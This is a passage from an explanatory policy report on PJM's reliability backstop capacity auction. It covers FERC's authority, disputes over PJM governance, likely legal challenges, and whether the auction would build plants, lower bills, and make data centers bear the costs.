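In the order, the commissioners claimed exclusive authority over the study of transmission service, because a study determines which upgrades are necessary and the cost of those upgrades ends up in federal transmission rates. They declined to decide how much further their authority over large loads might extend. On whether PJM would have enough power plants, they only asked for a report within 30 days.

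FERC also "strongly" encouraged PJM to file its own changes under section 205, which FERC could accept without first proving that the old rules were unlawful. PJM and many of its transmission owners asked for more time to file, and in August FERC paused the case for 90 days.

PJM's transmission owners told FERC that only they have the right to propose regional transmission rates, and that they would file the standard cost agreements themselves. A rule that makes data centers pay for power lines therefore depends on these utilities, which PJM doesn't control.

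The filings arrived on 16 November, Howland reported. FERC must decide whether PJM's proposed one-year review is fast enough, since the June order described a timely study of large-load service as taking 60 to 90 days. PJM's review would also cover power plants, so the two timelines aren't exactly comparable. FERC also asked PJM to avoid disrupting existing deals, so the changes would mostly affect later projects.

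### How independent is FERC?

FERC has five commissioners, and no party can hold more than three seats. The law lets the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Trump administration has contested similar limits at other agencies. The president also chooses the chair, who has considerable control over what the commission takes up and when.

Peter Lake, a director at the White House's National Energy Dominance Council, told a FERC conference in July that the administration "will not tolerate continued failure" at PJM, according to *FERC warns PJM’s power market players against inaction* (Tamborrino, Camacho and Aton, 2026). In October the Department of Energy intervened in the backstop case and cited the Statement of Principles, but legally that made it just another party asking FERC for a favorable ruling.

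FERC's decisions have mostly been what the administration wanted. It accepted the longer price cap, and its commissioners criticized PJM for initially scheduling the auction for after the White House's September date. But it then suspended the backstop plan a day before bidding was due to open, which ensured that PJM would miss that date. The suspension is only modest evidence of FERC's independence, because the department publicly supported it. FERC's response to Wright's proposal is better evidence, because he had asked for a broad federal role and the commissioners claimed only part of it.

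FERC has a practical reason to maintain some independence, because a court reviewing one of its orders will ask whether the evidence supports it. A letter from two cabinet secretaries and 13 governors is weak evidence that a rate is reasonable. According to Camacho, the commissioners warned at their January meeting that whatever followed the Statement must be legally durable and fair to customers.

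### The fight over who runs PJM

The governors' complaint is broader than any one auction, because they want a say in choosing the people who decide what PJM files. PJM's members currently choose those people.

The members are mostly companies that buy, sell or deliver power. They elect the board's nine voting managers, and in 2025 they removed two, including the chair, Mark Takahashi. They also vote on proposals, grouped into five sectors: transmission owners, generation owners, electric distributors, end-use customers and other suppliers. Each sector's score is the share of its votes in favor, from 0 to 1, and a major proposal needs a total above 3.335. If two sectors vote unanimously against it, the total can't exceed 3 and the proposal fails.

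Customers have at most a fifth of the vote in PJM, and governors have no vote. Altenburg counted 22 voting members in the customer sector, including large industrial companies, plus 15 state consumer advocates.

PJM's board can propose reliability rules under section 205 without the members' approval, so it could file the backstop plan after rejecting the plan that members preferred. It needs their approval to use section 205 to change the energy markets or transmission planning. Without that approval, the board has to use section 206 and prove that the existing rule is unlawful. PJM's chief executive, David Mills, told the July conference that the board would be more independent if it could file changes to PJM's operating agreement by itself. He also wanted to lengthen board terms from three years to between six and nine years.

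The governors had asked in 2025 to choose two board members. But PJM's members filled the two vacancies themselves, voting overwhelmingly for Robert Ethier and Le Xie while states called for a governance overhaul, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Members Confirm 2 Board Nominees; States Call for Governance Overhaul*.

Pennsylvania Governor Shapiro and American Electric Power, a utility that serves parts of several states, have both raised the possibility of leaving PJM. The utility could leave more easily, because utilities, not states, put their lines under PJM's control. Shapiro would need Pennsylvania's utilities to cooperate or a law compelling them to leave, and FERC would review the terms. A utility that left would still need capacity, so its customers would not escape the shortage.

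FERC's chair, Laura Swett, told the conference on 23 July that PJM faced a "grave legitimacy crisis". She gave PJM's members until the end of September to agree on credible reforms, and said that otherwise FERC would "use the full extent of our legal authority". Commissioner David LaCerte promised to use every legal authority "and maybe some more". In August FERC offered mediation, and PJM proposed eight reforms to make itself faster and more independent, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Outlines Governance Reforms* (2026).

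PJM's members voted on three plans, from PJM, the consumer advocates and a group of members, and approved only the members' plan. State officials objected that it would give members new rights to file proposals on resource adequacy (having enough capacity) and control over the states' say on the subject. Danielle Friel Otten, a Pennsylvania legislator, accused the members of "voting themselves veto power over the very decisions at issue".

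So the deadline led the members to an agreement, but the states rejected it. FERC has been slow to carry out its threat. As of 11 November, FERC's timeline (2026) listed nothing after the August offer of mediation. Earlier that month, the advocacy group Consumers for Better Grid had urged the commission to keep its promise, in *Federal Energy Regulators Must Stand by Promises to Reform PJM* (2026).

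How much FERC could impose is uncertain. Peskoe, who teaches at Harvard Law School, argues in *FERC has options for modernizing PJM's governance* (2026) that FERC's authority over transmission lets it change who holds filing rights at PJM and adjust the committee that nominates board members. Two older rulings by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suggest that FERC's authority is narrower. In *Atlantic City Electric v. FERC* (2002), the court held that FERC could not make PJM's utilities give up their right to propose rates. In 2004, it held that FERC could not replace the board of California's grid operator.

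Changing a nominating committee is a smaller step than replacing a board, so Peskoe may be right about that part. Taking filing rights from utilities that object looks harder. Even a voluntary change can fail. In June 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld FERC's rejection of a plan by transmission owners to let PJM make grid-planning decisions without the members' approval (Dreid 2026, *DC Circ. Backs FERC Rejection Of Grid-Planning Deal*).

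### Who could sue over the backstop auction

A company or agency that objects to FERC's ruling on the backstop must first ask FERC, within 30 days, to reconsider. If FERC rejects the request or doesn't act on it within another 30 days, the challenger can go to a federal appeals court. FERC issued a rule on 19 November clarifying what it means when a request goes unanswered, according to Troutman Energy Report.

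Suppliers and utilities that must pay the charge have the most obvious grounds to challenge it. Courts expect what a customer pays to roughly match the costs it causes or the benefits it receives. In 2009 the Seventh Circuit rejected the way PJM had spread the cost of certain new transmission lines across its region, because FERC had not shown that Midwestern utilities would benefit enough. A supplier could argue that the October formula charges it for new data centers while sparing older ones that rely on the same plants. PJM could answer with its July figures on large-load growth, unless the updated forecast undercuts them.

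Data center companies could claim undue discrimination, but that would be difficult because PJM would bill their electricity suppliers instead of the companies themselves. A company may therefore have more to gain from challenging the state rule that passes the charge on to it.

Owners of existing plants could object that they would earn less under the price cap than new plants do for equally reliable capacity. FERC could reply that a developer deciding whether to build needs a longer commitment than an owner whose plant is already running. This is a plausible reason to offer longer contracts, but it doesn't by itself justify a lower price for everyone else.

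Someone could also argue that PJM would be choosing power plants, a decision section 201 leaves to the states. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar claim about New England's capacity requirement, partly because states and utilities remained free to decide how to meet it. PJM would go further by picking individual plants, but it can't force anyone to build one, and states would still approve the sites. The claim would also be less convincing from a state whose governor had asked for the auction.

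Losing bidders could object to the timing, since PJM plans to set its final target a month after bidding closes. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, threw out a FERC order that let PJM change a parameter of its 2024/25 auction after receiving bids, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Awaiting FERC Response to Court Rejection of 2024/25 Capacity Auction Parameters*. But PJM changed the rules partway through that auction, and bidders will have a much weaker complaint if the backstop rules say in advance that the target will change, and how.

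A lawsuit would probably not stop bidding in March 2027, because an appeal usually takes a year or more and FERC's orders stay in force unless a court suspends them. But if a court later struck down only the division of the cost, PJM could owe top-ups to plants under construction without an approved way to collect the money. Developers worried about that risk may ask for a higher price.

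## Whether the plan would build plants and lower bills

Supporters of the plan claim that the auction would get power plants built, that it would lower bills, and that data centers would bear the cost. Any of these claims could prove true without the others. For example, PJM could sign contracts for plants that open too late to help with bills, or data centers could pay the full backstop charge while households kept paying more for energy.

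### Would the auction get plants built?

High prices have brought in little new capacity so far. In the December 2025 auction, PJM bought about 350 MW from new plants and 425 MW from expansions, out of 134 GW in total. These figures come from Charles River Associates, which works for PJM on the backstop procurement, but they match the 774 MW total in a results notice from PJM (2025). PJM reported that new plants supplied 317 MW and expansions 208 MW in the July 2026 auction.

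The prices had more effect on existing plants. In the year after the July 2024 auction, owners dropped plans to close 17 generating units with about 1,100 MW of connection rights, according to PJM. Gas plants sold 5,639 MW more capacity in the July 2026 auction than in the previous one. Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* attributes about 2,800 MW of that increase to higher reliability ratings, 2,000 MW to coal units converting to gas, and only 180 MW to upgrades at gas plants.

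The Electric Power Supply Association, a trade group for plant owners, argues that developers are responding, citing the 220 GW of projects in PJM's latest study round and more than 130 GW of interest in direct contracts with data centers. But many projects never get past this stage. Since 2020, developers have also canceled about 24 GW of projects that already had signed connection agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026).

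A 15-year contract would help a developer get a loan but not a turbine. In the same report, PJM argues that physical obstacles now matter more than its own procedures. PJM has an interest in that conclusion, since critics blame its connection queue for the shortage, but other evidence supports it. *PJM States Urge Action as Delays Threaten Reliability* (Oddsson Cricco, 2026), an article for the financial data firm FactSet, gives the example of Ohio's 1,100 MW Trumbull gas plant. Its developer proposed it in 2015, and it started up in December 2025.

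The table shows when a project would be ready if work began in May 2027, when PJM plans to announce the winners. The deadline is 1 June 2032.

| Estimate | Time needed | Ready by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PJM, schedule for its reference gas turbine plant | 44 months | January 2031 |
| PJM, construction cycle for a $2.5 billion plant | About 5 years | Mid-2032 |
| Reported waits for a gas turbine alone | 5–7 years | 2032–2034 |

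The last row comes from *PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) by Aurora Energy Research, a firm that sells forecasts to energy companies. PJM itself estimates the wait for turbines and large transformers at three to four years, up from 18 months. At the longer waits, a gas developer could meet the deadline only if it had ordered its turbine before the auction. The contract would then help finish a project already well advanced.

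The cost of connecting to the grid is another obstacle, and it varies widely. Aurora compares two gas plants proposed by the same developer, CPV. PJM estimated connection costs of $86 per kW for the first and $878 per kW for the second, which CPV later withdrew. Recovering these costs over a 15-year contract would add about $39/MW-day to the first plant's bid and $390/MW-day to the second's, assuming a 78% reliability rating and the 9.5% rate at which PJM discounts future payments.

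PJM has tried to speed up construction before. In 2025 its Reliability Resource Initiative gave selected projects a faster route through the connection studies, but no long-term price. Aurora writes that developers had withdrawn 2.5 GW of that capacity by February 2026, presumably because of high costs or construction problems. The backstop auction offers a long-term price but no faster connection.

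Whether there are enough projects depends on how much PJM wants to buy. In April, *PJM's Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), an analysis by the commercial property firm CBRE, counted less than 5 GW of gas and battery projects in PJM's queue that planned to open by mid-2031. Another 8.7 GW of gas plants had reportedly secured equipment. Together they fell short of the 15 GW PJM then wanted. But they would be more than enough for a 630 MW purchase, and could cover 6,831 MW if most of the gas plants opened on time and their owners chose to bid.

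PJM should therefore be able to meet a small target. The full 6,831 MW is possible by 2032 but far from certain, and very little of it would be ready in time for the 2028 shortage that PJM is trying to fix.

Some of the winners would also have been built without the auction. Aurora modeled a purchase of about 6 GW of gas plants opening between 2032 and 2034 and found that they displaced about 3 GW of other new plants, so the region gained only about half of what PJM bought. PJM excludes plants that have already sold capacity, which limits this problem but can't prevent it.

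### Is $555 enough?

PJM's limit of $555/MW-day on the average winning price should be high enough for a simple gas turbine if PJM's cost estimates are right. The limit comes from PJM's demand curve, whose maximum is always higher than PJM's estimate of what a new turbine needs from capacity payments.

Combined-cycle plants use less fuel per MWh but can cost more to build. Moses Sutton, an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas, told clients in July that $555 was "likely insufficient" by itself to get new ones built at about $3,000 per kW, Power Magazine reported. His bank recommends shares in several of PJM's largest plant owners. Some of those owners had proposed a lower limit of $420 for the backstop auction, but they may not be neutral about what a competitor's new plant needs.

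Aurora's figures allow a rough check. Its example is a combined-cycle plant in Ohio that costs $2,300 per kW to build. After the plant's expected earnings from energy, and from capacity once the contract ends, the contract would have to cover about $1,400 per kW in present value. At a 9.5% return over 15 years, each dollar of yearly income is worth $7.83 today, so:

price needed = $1,400,000 per MW ÷ (7.83 × 0.78 × 365) = about $630/MW-day

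The table repeats the calculation with a lower return and with a building cost of $3,000 per kW.

| Building cost per kW | Price needed at a 7% return | Price needed at a 9.5% return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2,300 | $540 | $630 |
| $3,000 | $810 | $940 |

Only the cheaper plant with low-cost financing falls below $555. To earn a 9.5% return, a plant that cost $3,000 per kW and had a $555 contract would need nearly twice the energy profits that Aurora expects. If it opened in 2032, it would also be under contract for only 11 years. Sutton's doubt therefore seems justified, although a few expensive plants could still win contracts because the limit applies to the average.

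There is less evidence about batteries. *PJM's 2028/29 capacity auction* (Modo Energy, 2026) found that a four-hour battery would earn about as much from capacity as in the previous auction, but it doesn't show how much revenue a new battery needs. At $555 per MW-day, a battery with a hypothetical rating of 50% would receive about $101,000 per MW each year. Over 15 years, at a 9.5% return, that would pay for about $790 per kW of construction costs. The owner of a more expensive battery would have to earn the rest by storing cheap power and selling it when prices rise, or by providing other services to the grid.

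### Would it lower bills?

By offering their capacity in the regular auctions at zero, the winning plants can lower the price for everyone who buys capacity.

A lower price will take years to reach bills. PJM plans to name the winners on 10 May 2027, after the base auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30. The winners could first affect the base auction for 2030/31, so customers would see no benefit from lower base prices before June 2030, and would wait longer for the benefit of plants that open later.

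The next table shows how new plants could affect the price if demand and all other supply stayed the same. It uses the supply, requirement and demand curve from the July 2026 auction.

| New supply added | Supply as a share of the requirement | Price without a cap | Price with the $325 cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.6% | $555 | $325 |
| 3,400 MW | 97.8% | $555 | $325 |
| 6,831 MW | 100% | $444 | $325 |
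| 10,000 MW | 102.0% | $245 | $245 |

Under the cap, buying the backstop auction's entire target would not lower the capacity price or customers' regular capacity charge. The target is exactly 100% of the requirement, and at that point the demand curve is still well above the $325 cap. A 630 MW purchase would not lower the price either if lower forecasts had already closed the rest of the gap. The new plants would still make blackouts less likely.

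The current cap ends in May 2030, just before the first base auction result that the winners could affect, so it would hide their effect on base prices only if officials extended it again.

Without a cap, closing the whole gap would lower the price from $555 to $444. At the amount of capacity bought in July, that would save about $5.6 billion a year, while top-ups would cost about $277 million a year if the new plants had contracts at $555. The 3 kW household used in earlier examples would save about $121 a year but still pay about $130 a year more than at the present $325 cap. So even if the auction lowers bills in the 2030s from what they would otherwise have been, they may not be lower than they are now.

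The saving also depends on closing most of the gap. In this example, the first 5,300 MW doesn't change the price, because supply is still below 99% of the requirement. If the winners' plants displaced other projects equal to half their capacity, as in Aurora's model, the region would gain about 3,400 MW and customers would save nothing on the regular charge. Displacement would probably be smaller during a severe shortage, because the high price would keep other developers interested, unless the winners took turbines those developers needed.

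Aurora's study is the most detailed published estimate, although it dates from February, before PJM had settled the design. In its first scenario, the 6 GW purchase lowers capacity prices in the mid-2030s. In the second, Aurora assumes that investors in other new plants see more political risk, which raises their cost of capital by two percentage points. Capacity prices are then higher by the end of the 2030s than they would have been without the auction. Aurora considers the second scenario more accurate, but its result depends heavily on the assumed two-point increase.

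CBRE thought the April version was unlikely to lower power or capacity prices. It expected data centers to sign private contracts with most of the new gas plants and batteries, leaving few for the regular auctions. But a data center with its own new plant also needs less capacity from everyone else, which weakens this objection. CBRE also noted that plants bought by PJM could push prices down for customers in areas that weren't short of capacity.

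The Natural Resources Defense Council projects that household bills could be about $70 a month higher by 2028 than before the price surge, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM targets data centre demand with 6GW backstop auction*. This figure doesn't show how much the plan would save. It also looks high for capacity alone, since even at the uncapped price of $555, the 3 kW household would pay only about $51 a month for it.

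So far, the price cap has saved customers more than the auction. Governor Shapiro's office, which has a political interest in the figure, says the cap will save the average Pennsylvania household about $207 on the 2028/29 auction, or 9% of its electricity bill.

New plants may also lower energy prices, as Sharma Frank argues in her CSIS commentary. But once any gas plant is built, its owner has reason to sell energy for little more than the cost of fuel, so any drop in prices would come from the extra plant, not the contract. New data centers would use much of the extra power. Batteries would do less to lower average energy prices, because they store power instead of generating it.

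### Costs that data centers would not bear

Even if every state passed the backstop charge on to data centers, other customers would still pay for several of their effects.

| Cost | Size | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backstop charge | Up to $573 million a year, at a $325 regular price | New data centers, if states require it |
| Higher regular capacity price | $6.3 billion for 2028/29, by the market monitor's estimate | Everyone who buys capacity at that price |
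| Higher energy prices | No estimate of the data centers' share; all energy costs $72.68/MWh | Everyone who buys energy at market prices |
| New transmission | Possibly billions of dollars; all transmission costs $19.88/MWh | Mostly all customers in the areas that benefit |

The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, says data centers add $6.3 billion to the cost of the regular auction, more than ten times the largest backstop charge. Data centers pay part of that, but households and other businesses pay much of the rest. The monitor told PJM in June that keeping new data centers in the regular auctions "would by definition impose significant costs on other customers". It wants PJM to remove them, which would protect existing customers far more than dividing the backstop charge perfectly.

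Higher energy prices could add about as much to a household's bill as the backstop charge. If data centers raised PJM's energy price by an illustrative 5%, a household that uses 10 MWh a year would pay about $36 more a year. The same household might owe $38 a year if its utility spread a large backstop charge over all its customers. No rule in the backstop plan would make data centers cover the cost of higher energy prices.

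The Natural Resources Defense Council largely supports the auction, but its main concern is transmission. PJM could buy a plant in Ohio to serve a data center in Virginia. The data center would pay for the contract, but other customers might have to help pay for the long-distance lines from the plant. Claire Lang-Ree, an advocate at the group, wants PJM to require new plants to be fairly close to the new demand.

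The group warns of "billions of dollars in hidden costs", which could still be a modest charge per person when spread over 67 million people. If PJM needed $10 billion of new lines and utilities recovered 12% of the cost each year, the charge would be $1.2 billion a year, or about $18 per person, including what people pay indirectly through businesses. That would still be more than twice the largest backstop charge.

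Local equipment can have a larger effect on bills in a small area. Sharma Frank gives the example of a $50 million substation built for a data center. If the utility adds the cost to everyone's rates, residential bills can rise even if the auction makes power cheaper. The special rates in Ohio and Virginia deal with this cost better than PJM's plan does.

If a state does nothing, suppliers with no data center customers could also have to pay part of the backstop charge. In comments made before PJM's April proposal, the Joint Consumer Advocates said it was neither rational nor fair to charge such suppliers. They wanted data centers to decide directly how much capacity PJM would buy for them.

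### Who carries the risk of an unneeded plant

In the regular market, investors lose money if they build a plant that nobody needs. Under a backstop contract, whoever pays the charge bears much of that risk until 2043. CBRE warned that high prices could stay on customers' bills into the mid-2040s, although its analysis assumed the April rules.

The main argument for moving the risk is that investors charge a lot to carry it. In the calculation above, lowering the required return from 9.5% to 7% reduces the price of the $2,300 plant from $630 to $540, which saves about $33 million a year for 1,000 MW of unforced capacity. A long contract might plausibly have an effect of that size.

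This is a good bargain if customers are likely enough to need the plant. If they would otherwise pay $630 only for a plant they needed, paying $540 whether or not they need it saves money on average as long as the chance of not needing it is below about one in seven. Demand is growing quickly, so a plant is unlikely to go unneeded for all 15 years.

Developers would keep some of the risk, including construction costs, delays and changes in a plant's rating. MN8 Energy, a developer with a commercial interest in private deals, argues that private contracts would share such risks more efficiently and make PJM less likely to pay for unneeded plants. For example, a data center and a developer can agree that the price will rise if the grid connection costs more than expected, which PJM's bidders can't do. But private deals may not together provide enough capacity for the region.

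### Whether investors will wait for the next contract

A developer that expects PJM to offer more long contracts has a reason to delay. Paying new and existing plants differently has raised similar concerns in other regions. Aurora notes that in 2020 FERC ordered New England's grid operator to end a seven-year price guarantee for new plants because of its "price suppressive effects". In 2025, New York's grid operator decided against separate prices for new and existing plants, citing risks to reliability.

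Existing plants can also leave PJM for higher prices elsewhere, which would offset some of the supply that new plants add. After officials announced PJM's price cap, the Cordova plant in Illinois signed a contract to supply capacity to the neighboring region for 2027/28, according to Aurora. PJM reported in February that prices elsewhere were sometimes higher than its capped price, and that the option to sell there affected plant owners' offers.

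But leaving the market alone also has a risk, because investors weren't building much before the White House got involved. PJM says frequent changes to its market rules, many of which it started itself, had already made developers hesitant to commit billions of dollars. Julia Hoos, the Aurora analyst who warned of repeated interventions, also said in July that the current system "doesn’t work to bring online new capacity" (quoted in Howland (2026), *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

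The criticism is strongest if PJM presents the auction as a single event and then has to repeat it. Aurora estimated in February that PJM could be 24 GW short by 2030 and 55 GW short by 2035 if it added no new plants beyond those already committed. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts, but closing a gap even half that size would take far more than one backstop auction. Investors could plan better if PJM announced in advance whether it would offer more long contracts, and under what conditions.

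### Gas, solar and batteries

In January, environmental groups criticized the plan for leaving out clean energy. Julia Kortrey of the advocacy group Evergreen Action called the omission "glaring" and said clean sources were the fastest and cheapest way to meet new demand, according to Inside Climate News' *Clean Energy Advocates Criticize ‘Glaring’ Omission in White House Plan*. Others worried that gas plants would move ahead of solar and wind projects that had waited years to connect to the grid.

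The design PJM's board approved in July favors whatever can open first, with no preference for gas or other "baseload" plants. Energy-Storage.news expected batteries to have a significant advantage because they are quick to build. One group of projects PJM is now studying includes 6,416 MW of batteries and 5,460 MW of gas.

Solar farms would earn much less than gas plants of the same size because of how PJM measures capacity. At a 7% rating, a 100 MW solar farm could sell only 7 MW, which would earn about $1.4 million a year at $555. A 100 MW combined-cycle gas plant would earn $15.8 million. PJM says solar's rating is low because the risk of shortages is shifting toward winter, when demand can peak around dawn. The rating is a fair basis for buying capacity, but it leaves out the energy that solar farms produce during the rest of the year.

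Solar isn't always quick to build either. PJM cites research from Columbia University's Sabin Center that found at least 30% of large wind and solar projects are canceled during siting, largely because of local restrictions and opposition. A backstop contract wouldn't remove those obstacles.

Elowyn Corby of Vote Solar and other clean energy advocates also feared that the plan would make the region more dependent on gas. The backstop contracts fix only the price of capacity, so if gas prices rise, customers will pay more for energy even if the new plants keep the capacity price down.
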